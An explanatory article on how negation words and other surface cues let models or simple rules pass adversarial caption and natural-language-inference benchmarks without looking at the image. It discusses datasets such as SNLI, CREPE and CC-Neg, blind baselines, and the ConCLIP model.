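# Negation words and other shortcut cues in adversarial caption benchmarks

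## What is an adversarial caption test, and what counts as a shortcut?

An adversarial caption benchmark tests AI models that relate language to images, video or sound. A typical item has one image and two captions, and the model has to pick the true one, called the positive caption. The false caption, called a hard negative or, in some papers, a foil, differs from it by only a few words. The items are adversarial because their builders write or select them so that a model is likely to choose wrongly. A near-copy of the true caption works well for this because almost every word in it still fits the image.

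Benchmark builders mostly use these tests to measure compositionality, meaning a model's grasp of how the parts of a description combine, such as who is sitting on what or which colour belongs to which object. A model that recognises a baby, a bed and a laptop in a photograph can tell its caption from one about a football match, but recognising the objects isn't enough to work out who is sitting on what.

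*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MAC benchmark, illustrates the task with a photograph whose true caption is "A baby is sitting on a bed and reaching for the laptop keys". Of the four false versions below, only the swapped one comes from the paper.

- Replace a word: "A baby is sitting on a sofa and reaching for the laptop keys."
- Swap two nouns: "A bed is sitting on a baby and reaching for the laptop keys."
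- Add a detail: "A baby is sitting on a bed beside a sleeping cat and reaching for the laptop keys."
- Insert "not": "A baby is sitting on a bed and not reaching for the laptop keys."

Benchmark builders can constrain these edits to avoid wrong labels and unintended differences between captions. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces one element of a caption with another of the same type, chosen from those absent from the image's scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the picture and their relationships. This guards against a "false" caption that is actually true. *Auto-Comp* (2026) swaps elements with a program instead of having a language model rewrite the sentence, so the two captions have the same length and differ only in the swapped elements.

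### How a model picks a caption

Much of this research tests CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) in a shared space. The match between a caption with vector t and an image with vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. CLIP's answer is whichever of the two captions has the higher cosine with the image. For the baby photograph, Ahn and colleagues report 0.34 for the true caption and 0.37 for a version in which the baby is "accidentally typing an email", so CLIP gets that item wrong.

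CLIP's training makes such errors less surprising. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. The wrong captions come from other pictures in the batch, and hardly any will be near-copies of the right one, so a model can do very well at this task while learning little about who sits on whom.

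Generative vision-language models, which write text in reply to an image and a prompt, do not normally answer with a cosine, and researchers get an answer out of them in several ways. One is to ask whether a caption matches the image and compare the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Ahn and colleagues did this with the open model LLaVA-1.5, using

score = e^Yes / (e^Yes + e^No)

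which gives each caption a number between 0 and 1. Another is to measure how probable the model finds each caption given the image, averaged over its words. The averaging matters: Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, found that leaving it out raised the score of one older model, BLIP-2, by about 11 percentage points on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose false captions come from ChatGPT.

The most direct method is to show the model both options and ask it to choose, but the order of the options can affect the answer. When Delisle and Perona asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two images fitted a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time when the correct image came first and 30.0% when it came second. They ran every question in both orders and averaged the results.

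With two captions to choose from, a random guess is right half the time, so chance is 50%, but this figure depends on how ties are scored. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that if a model gives both captions the same score, common software returns whichever is listed first, and many benchmarks list the correct caption first. A model whose parameters are all zero could then score 100%.

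An average score near 50% can also hide a strong preference for one word. On What's Up, a benchmark of spatial relations between two objects, Delisle and Perona found that one version of CLIP chose correctly 92.2% of the time when the true caption had "on" and the false one had "under", but only 22.3% of the time when "under" was true and "on" was false. The model mostly chose "on" regardless of the picture, so it would have scored about 92% on a test made up only of "on" photographs.

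Some benchmarks therefore add a second image, which the false caption does describe, and have the model match both captions to both images. A model that guesses will pick the right caption for both images 25% of the time (½ × ½). The strictest version also requires the right image for each caption, so both correct pairings must outscore both incorrect ones. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and 4 of those put the correct pairings on top, so chance is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. CLIP scores 3.9% on the "on" and "under" pairs.

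### Contradiction and entailment

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs of sentences into entailment, contradiction and neutral. One sentence entails another when its truth guarantees the other's. For example, "a baby is sitting on a bed and reaching for the laptop keys" entails "a baby is sitting on a bed". Two sentences contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same scene. A pair is neutral when neither relation holds.

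The sofa caption contradicts the true caption, provided both describe the same baby at the same moment. The caption with "not" contradicts it more firmly, because a baby cannot both reach and not reach for the same keys at once. The cat caption entails the true caption, so the two are compatible. The cat caption is false only because there is no cat in the photograph, so whoever builds the item has to check the photograph.

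Ahn and colleagues run into this with a "vintage bed" version of their caption, which they count as a failed attempt because it does not change the original meaning. Their automatic check accepts an altered caption only if several NLI models all put its entailment score below 0.5. This condition is weaker than contradiction, so the email caption passes even though a baby reaching for laptop keys may well be typing an email by accident.

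### Shortcut cues and blind baselines

A shortcut cue is a surface feature of an item that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the designer wants to test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut more generally as a decision rule that works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart were smelling the paint, and they could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for odour. In another, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

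The same thing can happen with captions. Someone who uses a model to search a photo library or check the caption under a news picture supplies one sentence, without an altered version beside it. The model can no longer use any cue that the altered version carried, so a score it earned through that cue is a poor guide to how it will perform in these uses. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, adding more test items made the same way doesn't help, because they contain the cue too.

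The usual way to look for cues is to take the picture away. A blind baseline is a model or rule that answers from the text alone, and if the text gives nothing away it should score about 50%. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, used LLaMA2-13B, a language model with no vision at all. For a caption C made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) c₁, c₂ and so on, it computes

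log P(C) = log P(c₁) + log P(c₂ | c₁) + log P(c₃ | c₁, c₂) + …

and the baseline picks the caption with the higher total. A high blind score proves that the answer can be had from the text. It does not prove that CLIP, or any other model that was given the picture, got its answer that way.

### The four captions without the picture

Without the photograph, a reader has no good way to choose between "bed" and "sofa", because babies sit on both. Test designers want this, but whether a swap achieves it depends on the word. If "piano" had replaced "laptop", most people would guess that "laptop" was correct, since few pianos stand within reach of a bed. Bordes and colleagues make the same point with a coffee cup. People photograph coffee cups on top of tables, so a model can choose "on top of the table" without using the image.

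A reader can reject the swapped caption without seeing the image, because beds do not reach for things. Yet CLIP gives this caption, in which the bed sits on a baby, a higher cosine similarity to the image than the true caption. Udandarao and colleagues found an even plainer case in ARO, an earlier benchmark: "The park is playing in the boy."

An item's difficulty is separate from how well it measures the intended skill. An item is hard for a model if that model tends to get it wrong. It measures the intended skill if a correct answer requires looking at the picture and understanding how the things in it relate. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the item, and it doesn't carry over very well from one model to another. When Ahn and colleagues selected captions to fool CLIP, 42% counted as successful deceptions against CLIP, but only 20% against BLIP, another image–text model.

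A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the altered words. Delisle and Perona made about 22 altered versions of each of 80 scenes. For each of 22 CLIP-style models, they ranked the scenes by how clearly the model preferred the right captions. Seventeen scenes ranked in the bottom quarter for at least half of the models, and the difficulty there came largely from the scene rather than the particular edit. A benchmark builder who keeps every item that CLIP gets wrong will therefore still have to find out what those items measure.

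Adding a cat to the false caption gives a hint to a reader who can't see the picture. Each extra detail is one more thing that could be false, and if the builder always makes the false caption by adding something, the longer caption is always the false one. A language model that adds up log-probabilities follows this rule without being designed to, because every additional word lowers the total. On the SugarCrepe items that add an object, Udandarao and colleagues got 92.0% from LLaMA2-13B this way, against 77.2% for CLIP, which was given the picture. The language model's high score came from caption length, and it dropped to 16.3% when they divided the total by length.

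The remaining caption says the baby is not reaching for the laptop keys. It is grammatical, barely longer than the original, and describes an ordinary scene, so knowing about babies or furniture doesn't help a reader reject it. It is also convenient as a hard negative, because adding one word guarantees that it is false whenever the original is true, so nobody has to check the photograph. But after a few dozen similar items, a reader might start rejecting any caption with "not" on sight and be right nearly every time. Ahn and colleagues, citing the earlier CREPE benchmark, class negation among the "trivial solutions" and filter it out.

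## How did "no" and "not" come to signal contradiction in test data?

The link between negation and falsehood predates image-caption benchmarks. It comes from natural language inference, for which researchers built very large datasets between 2015 and 2018 by asking people to write sentences. The models of that period are obsolete, but the datasets are still in use, and the way people wrote them shows why false sentences so easily end up containing "not".

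### Writing a false sentence to order

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, were given captions of Flickr photographs. For each caption, called the premise, a worker wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction items. MultiNLI, a follow-up with about 433,000 pairs, used the same procedure on premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction and telephone conversations.

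*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes three hypotheses for the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, and the neutral one is that the woman sells the sticks to support her family. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

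A worker can contradict a caption by repeating part of it with "not" or "nobody", which takes less thought than coming up with something else that the scene rules out. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers settled on methods like this to write quickly. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) points out that the task also gave workers no reason to look for a less obvious contradiction.

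The workers don't seem to have got the idea of using negation from SNLI's instructions. The example there paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch", which has no negation marker. Other parts of the example probably did influence them. Its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset.

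Negation came to signal contradiction because workers used it more often in false sentences than in true ones. A true sentence can contain "not". If dogs are running, for example, "The dogs are not asleep" is a valid entailment. But workers had little need for negation in true sentences, because they could write one more easily by leaving out part of the premise or making it vaguer. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

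### Guessing the label without the premise

Researchers call a pattern like this an annotation artifact, a regularity that comes from how people wrote the items and not from the task itself. To measure how much such patterns reveal about the labels, Gururangan and colleagues ran a blind baseline, which in NLI means hiding the premise. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

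The classifier got 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. MultiNLI has two test sets, one from the same genres as its training data and one from new genres. The classifier got 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label.

Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They also tested eight other datasets, including MPE, whose hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, so nobody had to write a false sentence on request. On MPE, the blind model did no better than always guessing the most common label (42.4%). This suggests that the writing task caused the problem in SNLI, although a dataset can leak answers in other ways. In SPR, another of the ten datasets, a program generated the hypotheses from existing linguistic annotations,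 and the blind model still scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label. Some of what it had learned was general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

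The numerator is the share of hypotheses that have both the word and the label. The denominator is the share expected if the two were independent. PMI is 0 when there is no link, positive when the word and the label occur together more often than expected, and negative when they occur together less often.

Take "sleeping". By Poliak and colleagues' count, 88% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain it are contradictions, while contradictions make up about a third of all hypotheses. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(word) leaves just these two numbers:

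PMI = log₂(0.88 ÷ ⅓) = log₂ 2.64 ≈ 1.4

For "Nobody" the share is 100%, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. No word can score higher when there are three equally common labels. However, a word that occurs only once in the whole dataset also scores 1.58, so Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to each count before calculating. This pulls rare words towards 0. (Statistical tests, which take a word's frequency into account, are another way to deal with the problem.) These are the five words with the highest PMI for each label:

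| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat |
| MultiNLI | some, yes, something, sometimes, various | also, because, popular, many, most | never, no, nothing, any, none |

All the contradiction words for MultiNLI are negative except "any", which often follows a negative. The SNLI list is more mixed, and "not" is on neither list. SNLI's list includes "sleeping" because it contradicts almost any activity, and photographs on Flickr mostly show people doing things. "Cat" is probably there because so many of the photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues also found that "alone" and "empty" signal contradiction. These words can convey the same idea as "nobody" without looking like negation.

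Negation accounts for only part of the 67% blind score on SNLI, where "no" occurs in 1.2% of contradictions and "sleeping" in 3.2%. Negative words are more common in MultiNLI, where "no" occurs in 7.6% of contradictions and "never" in 5.0%, yet the blind score is lower. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different strategies, none of which dominates the data.

They then tested how much full models, which see both sentences, depended on these patterns. They split each test set into items the blind classifier had got right and items it had got wrong. The best of their three models, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the items the blind classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Much of DIIN's success thus came from items it could have answered without the premise. However, 72.7% probably underestimates what DIIN could do without cues, because the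 items the blind classifier got wrong include some whose wording suggests the wrong label. A model that relies on such cues at all will do worse on those items than on items with no cue.

Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no". The word then occurs mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. They thought it better to balance such words across all the labels.

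### Does an irrelevant "not" change the answer?

As with captions, a high blind score does not show whether models that see both sentences use the cue. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) looked for signs that they do in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first examined 100 MultiNLI items that a leading model had got wrong and attributed 13 of the errors to negation. In one item, the premise was that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model answered contradiction, although the premise entails the hypothesis.

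They then added the words "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. One hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The extra words are always true, so the correct label stays the same. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should answer "contradiction" more often.

Accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average across six models. The additional mistakes were pairs that the models wrongly labeled neutral. The models did not label more entailed or neutral pairs as contradictions than before. Naik and colleagues argue that the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and that this mattered more than the negation.

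Their results from adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, support this. On development items from the same genres as the training data, the six models averaged 70.5% on the original items, 53.3% with "and true is true" and 47.2% with "and false is not true". Most of the drop therefore came from adding an irrelevant phrase, with or without negation. Extra training didn't help much. It raised one model's score with "and false is not true" from 51.4% to 68.9%, but the same model got only 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red".

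Although there are only 13 ordinary errors, they are thus better evidence than the large drop in the stress test that models used negation as a shortcut.

### "Nobody is", ten years later

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) re-examined SNLI a decade after its release, using a small language model called ELECTRA-Small. The model scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Among the word pairs in the training data that signaled contradiction, "nobody is" ranked highest. It occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, as do all 340 uses of "nobody has". The share is 93% for "no one" and 86% for "is sleeping".

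It makes sense that negation would signal contradiction in photo captions. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts "A boy in a large pool" because the boy is someone in a pool.

To fix this, Román Jaimes kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" would be true if the pool were empty. In one published example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the new premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline inside. GPT-5 mini wrote the new premises, changing as few words as possible. Román Jaimes then kept only those that both AI judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved. The judges had to assume that the premise mentioned everything in the scene, because otherwise a sentence with "nobody" would hardly ever follow from it.

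Each suspect phrase now appears equally often with two different labels. Some benchmarks add a second image to a caption test, which has the same effect.

The main measure, called consistency, is the share of pairs in which a model labels both the original and the rewritten item correctly. A blind model scores 0% because it is given the same hypothesis both times and so gives the same answer. The ordinary model labelled 81.6% of the single items correctly but only 63.5% of the pairs. Further training on pairs of this kind raised consistency to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on the original SNLI items from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes avoided most of that loss by mixing in an equal number of ordinary SNLI items, newly sampled for each pass through the data. Consistency was again 81.0%, and accuracy on SNLI was 88.4%.

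The result is promising, but the test was narrow. It used one small model and 468 test pairs, and the same procedure produced both the training and test pairs. Some of the gain may come from the small model adapting to the way GPT-5 mini edits a premise.

### Asking writers not to negate

Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) tried to keep the cue from arising when they built *OCNLI*, a Chinese dataset, with 145 language students. They compared four sets of instructions. The first was the same as MultiNLI's. The second asked for three hypotheses per label instead of one, in the hope that writers would run out of easy ideas. The third added a bonus for varied sentences and for contradictions without negation. The fourth allowed a negation word in only one of the three contradictions and cut the pay of writers who broke the rule.

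Asking for more sentences did not help. Of the hypotheses with the common negation word *méiyǒu*, 78% were contradictions under the first instructions and 79% under the second. With the bonus, the word dropped out of the top three cues, but "any" and "ever" remained. Under the strict rule, "only" replaced all the negation words among the top cues, and 83% of the hypotheses with one Chinese word for "only" were contradictions.

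The rule removed the word it targeted, but a model could still often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On a test set containing only items from the third and fourth versions, a hypothesis-only model scored 65.0%, compared with 62.0% for a similar test on MultiNLI. The stricter instructions did make the items harder for models given both sentences. One model, trained on a Chinese translation of MultiNLI, scored 78.9% on items from the first version and 70.8% on items from the fourth.

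In *I'm Not Mad*, Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers short descriptions of events and asked them to write opposite events. They were building a collection of commonsense knowledge and wanted a separate category for contradictions that don't use negation. They told workers, "Please don't trivially negate", and listed words to avoid unless the worker felt one was necessary, including "no", "not", "nothing", "never" and "lack of". Benchmark builders who now use a language model to write false captions sometimes give it much the same instruction.

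Some workers used negation despite the instruction, so Jiang and colleagues removed those events afterwards. The remaining events included "X plays games all day" as the opposite of "X works hard all day", and "X buys a car" as the opposite of "X buys a bicycle". As the second pair shows, avoiding "not" can produce sentences that don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can buy both a car and a bicycle. "X does not buy a bicycle" would have clearly contradicted "X buys a bicycle".

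Datasets can also be built without asking anyone to write a false sentence. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) turned questions and answers into statements, so that "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" became "Liz called Taylor". They used wrong answers from multiple-choice tests to make hypotheses that do not follow from the text. In a sample of 2,000 pairs about film plots, the words most typical of these hypotheses included "police" and "car" but no negation words. The drawback was that the labels were less certain. Crowd workers rated about a fifth of the statements made from wrong answers as likely to be true.

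Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) kept the request in *IndoNLI* but compared two groups of writers. The lay writers were 27 computer science students, whose instructions suggested several ways to write a hypothesis, including adding words such as adjectives or negation words. The expert writers were five of the paper's authors, each with at least seven years' experience in language technology. They also had to record the kind of reasoning each item required, such as arithmetic or knowledge of idioms, and spread their items across these kinds.

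A blind model scored 59.8% on the students' test items and 46.0% on the experts'. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 36.7% and 34.9%. The experts' items contained much weaker cues, but the comparison somewhat overstates the difference. The blind model had trained only on students' sentences, so, as Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge, it could not have learned any habits peculiar to the experts. *Tidak*, the ordinary Indonesian word for "not", was still the word most closely tied to contradiction in the experts' data, where 62% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions, compared with 80% in the students' data.

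## Why can a negated caption be rejected without looking at the image?

Some caption benchmarks contain a far stronger negation cue than SNLI, where negation was only one clue among many. In these benchmarks, a program or a language model put "no", "not" or "without" into every false caption of a certain type. The true captions describe what is in the picture, so they rarely contain these words.

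### How well a word-spotting rule does

Take a rule that reads two captions, picks the one without a negation marker, and guesses if both or neither have one. Let p be the share of false captions that contain a marker and q the share of true captions that do. There are three kinds of item:

- Only the false caption has a marker (share a of all items), and the rule is right.
- Only the true caption has a marker (share b), and the rule is wrong.
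- Both or neither have one (share 1 − a − b), and the rule is right half the time.

Adding these up gives

accuracy = a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

Items where both captions have a marker count towards both p and q, so they cancel out when q is subtracted from p. This means that a − b equals p − q, and

accuracy = ½ + ½(p − q)

A benchmark builder therefore needs only two counts to work out what the rule would score.

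| False captions with a marker (p) | True captions with a marker (q) | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 2% | 64% |
| 2% | 0% | 51% |

The top row describes a test in which every false caption is negated. The middle row could describe a mixed benchmark in which negation is one type of edit among several. Its 64% accuracy is an average over two groups of items. If markers occur independently in the two captions, exactly one caption contains a marker in about 31% of items, and the rule gets about 95% of those right. On the rest, it guesses at random. In the bottom row, the few stray markers barely affect accuracy.

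If negation markers are more common in true captions than in false ones, the rule of picking the caption without a marker scores below 50%, and the opposite rule scores above it. The cue disappears only when markers are equally common in both. Adding more false captions to each item doesn't help, because the rule still picks the true caption whenever it is the only one without a marker.

### CREPE's negated captions

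*CREPE* (Ma, Hong et al., 2022) built negated captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with scene graphs. For each photograph, a program followed a random path through the scene graph and collected 4 to 12 elements (objects, attributes or relationships). A template or GPT-3 turned these into a true caption. The program then negated either the whole caption or one element. For example, "Yellow vase on top of television" became "There is no yellow vase on top of television" or "Vase that is not yellow on top of television". Each image has one true caption and five negated ones, so random guessing is right 1 time in 6, or 16.7%.

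Negating one element doesn't always make a caption false. If there are two dogs on a building and only one is black, "black dog on a building" and "dog that is not black on a building" are both true. The program therefore didn't negate "black" if the scene graph listed another dog on the building that wasn't black. But scene graphs leave things out, so some of the negated captions were still true.

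Two annotators who checked a sample judged 72.4% of the negated captions to be false, as intended, compared with 91.6% of the captions in which the program had replaced an element. They agreed with each other on only 59.5% of the negated captions. Two people who each judged a random 72.4% of captions to be false would agree about 60% of the time (0.724² + 0.276²). The check therefore suggests that many labels are wrong but doesn't reliably identify which ones.

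The answer key marks every negated caption as false, so a rule that rejects any caption containing a negation marker scores 100% as long as the true captions contain no such markers. Wrong labels lower the score of a model that examines the image carefully, but they don't affect the rule's score.

CLIP-type models did far worse. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 15.9% on the shortest captions and between 30.6% and 41.3% on longer ones. The larger ViT-L/14 scored 13.8% on the shortest and at most 27.2% on longer ones. A similar model trained on a different set of images stayed between 8.6% and 11.4% at every length, well below chance, so it must have tended to score the negated captions higher. ALBEF, whose training includes judging directly whether an image and a text match, did best, with 75.8% on the shortest captions and between 40% and 48% on the others.

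Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) left negated captions out of *SUGARCREPE*, a benchmark designed to remove text-only cues, because, they write, negation introduces "irreducible keyword artifacts". They add in a footnote that anyone can pick out the false caption by checking for "no" or "not".

"Irreducible" is a fair description of this cue. Rewriting a caption can't remove the negation, because the negation is what makes the caption false, though it can fix the clumsy wording that CREPE's method also produces, such as "A red fire not hydrant on a city sidewalk". Discarding only some of the items doesn't remove the cue either. If no true caption has a marker, q is 0, and p − q reaches 0 only when every negated caption is gone.

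### CC-Neg's negated captions

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, kept the negated captions and improved the wording. They used Google's language model PaLM-2 to write false captions for images in Conceptual Captions, a collection of images and captions from the web. PaLM-2 split each original caption into a subject and a list of details about it, then negated a randomly chosen detail using "not", "no" or "without". For example, "A woman walks her dog on the beach" became "A woman walks on the beach without her dog", and "Dining table with kitchen in the background" became "Dining table with no kitchen".

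The resulting dataset, CC-Neg, has 228,246 images, each with one true and one negated caption. Its negated captions read more naturally than CREPE's. A model that rates the plausibility of statements gave them an average score of 0.347, compared with 0.232 for CREPE's.

The marker is still there, however. PaLM-2 sometimes left the chosen object out of the caption instead of negating it, and Singh and colleagues discarded those captions as errors. This makes p equal to 1 by design. They don't report q, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, counted negation in LAION-400M, another web collection, and found it in 0.70% of captions. If the true captions in CC-Neg contain it equally rarely, the word-spotting rule scores

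½ + ½(1 − 0.007) = 99.65%

Park and colleagues criticise CREPE's negation items and CC-Neg because both treat captions with negation as always false, so a model can find the answer just by checking for negation.

The models that Singh and colleagues tested did poorly on CC-Neg, as models had on CREPE. CLIP scored 66.4%, BLIP 63.5% and FLAVA, another image–text model, 60.8%, where chance is 50%.

### Why are the items hard for CLIP?

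CLIP struggles with items that a one-line rule can solve because the word that rule checks for has little effect on CLIP's scores.

Singh and colleagues showed this with image classification. CLIP normally classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and choosing the best match. They changed every sentence to the form "this is not a photo of a dog". CLIP's accuracy at picking the class in the picture fell by only 0.98 percentage points on average over eight datasets, so it generally still matched a picture of a dog with "this is not a photo of a dog". A model that handled negation correctly would have avoided the sentence naming what was in the picture.

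In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 sentences saying that an object was in the image and 24 saying that it was not, for each of several objects. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's text vectors, the positive and negative sentences about an object overlapped. Two captions with nearly the same vector also have nearly the same cosine with any image, so small differences in wording can decide which one scores higher. The effect of "not" also seems to weaken as captions get longer. On the CC-Neg items with "not" that Singh and colleagues set aside for testing, CLIP scored 68.1% when the caption made one statement about its subject and 56.9% when it made five.

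CLIP's training data probably explains much of this. People seldom mention what is missing from a picture when they caption it. Only 0.70% of LAION-400M captions contain negation, and even those are often no help. Park and colleagues give the example of a picture of ribs with a caption saying that the cook "will NOT fail with this technique". Another caption is about how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". The negation in these captions doesn't refer to anything missing from the picture, so a model can't learn from them what absence looks like.

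CLIP's low scores are therefore evidence of a weakness, and CREPE and CC-Neg helped expose it. But a high score doesn't show that a model has overcome the weakness. A model can score well by learning to detect the negation word, whether or not it also learns to check the caption against the image. This matters more as models get better at processing language. Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA, which contains a full language model, handled negation much better than CLIP did, even though it uses CLIP's image encoder.

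Detecting the marker doesn't guarantee a high score either, because a model may give the negated wording a higher probability. Ma, Li and Liang (2023), in *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested seven generative models on CREPE's negation items, after filtering out items with a strong language cue. They scored each caption by the probability the model gave it, given the image. The smaller version of LLaVA got 59.0% and the larger one 7.6%, where chance is 16.7%. Poorer vision is an unlikely explanation, because the larger model was slightly better on captions with a replaced element (38.3% against 35.0%). It seems to have given the negated sentences a higher probability. The highest score was 87.2%, from a model called Emu. But Emu got only 2.8% on a test in which the correct option was a bare list of things in the picture and the wrong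 ones were fluent sentences about something else.

### Training a model to reject negated captions

Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, and tested it on pairs of captions made with CREPE's method. CLIP scored 76.9% on the negation items before this training and 61.2% after ordinary training on COCO captions. When the training also included negated captions as wrong answers, it scored 99.5%, slightly above the human score of 99.3%.

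Adding the negated captions to training improved almost nothing else. Compared with ordinary training, the score rose from 77.1% to 77.2% on replaced words and from 68.8% to 68.9% on swapped words. On SugarCrepe, which has no negated captions, no category's score changed by more than about half a point. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that models trained this way learn to exploit the artifacts rather than getting better at compositionality. The evidence for that is strong here, because a model that had learned to compare captions with images more carefully should have improved on other kinds of edits too.

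Singh and colleagues also built a model called CoN-CLIP, or ConCLIP in later papers, by keeping CLIP's image encoder fixed and training its text encoder on 188,246 CC-Neg items. They added a second image to each item, called a distractor image, that roughly fits the negated caption. For "A building in the sunset", this would be a building without a sunset. They selected each distractor automatically from COCO, choosing the image whose CLIP similarity to the subject most exceeded its similarity to the negated object.

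The training combines three losses, quantities that the training tries to make small. For an image I with true caption c, the first is

L₁ = −log [ exp(s(I, c)/τ) / Σ exp(s(I, x)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. The sum runs over every caption x in the batch, both true and negated. L₁ is small when the image matches its own caption much better than any other caption. L₂ is small when each true caption matches its own image better than it matches the other images and the distractors. L₃ is small when each distractor image matches its negated caption. The final loss is the average of the three.

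In L₁, a negated caption is never the right answer. The text encoder can therefore lower L₁ by moving all captions with a negation marker away from all images, regardless of their content. L₃ counteracts this because its right answer is the negated caption.

On the 40,000 items kept for testing, CLIP scored 65.7% and ConCLIP 99.7%. Singh and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the losses:

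| Training | Score on CC-Neg |
|---|---|
| L₁ only (negated captions, no distractor images) | 99.76% |
| L₂ only (distractor images, no negated captions) | 56.07% |
| L₁ and L₂ | 99.72% |
| All three | 99.70% |

L₁ alone is enough for a near-perfect score, so we can't tell from the score whether the model learned what negation means from the distractor images. The score is also very close to the 99.65% estimated above for the word-spotting rule.

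ConCLIP did a little worse on "no", which occurs in only about 1% of the test items. It scored between 92% and 97% on captions with "no" and at most three statements about their subject, and over 99% on captions with "not" or "without". This suggests that it learned the individual words from examples, although the numbers are small.

A model trained with L₁ on CREPE's negated captions scored only 69.8% on CC-Neg. It had apparently learned something narrower than "reject any caption with a negation word", perhaps CREPE's phrasing.

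### Did ConCLIP learn negation?

Singh and colleagues argue that ConCLIP did learn negation. Their most direct evidence from outside CC-Neg is the classification test with "this is not a photo of a dog", in which accuracy fell by 0.98 points for CLIP and 62.03 for ConCLIP. CC-Neg negates details of a scene, not its main subject, so ConCLIP was applying what it had learned to a new kind of sentence.

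This shows that ConCLIP responds to "not", but a model could get a large drop in two ways. It could understand the sentences and avoid the one about the object in the picture, in which case its accuracy with the negated sentences should be close to zero. Or it could treat all the negated sentences as much the same, whatever object they name, and its accuracy should then be close to chance, which averages about 2% over the eight datasets. ConCLIP averages about 74% in the paper's main classification results. If it did about as well here with the ordinary sentences, a drop of 62 points leaves it at roughly 12%, so it would still choose the sentence that denies what is in the picture more often than random guessing would.

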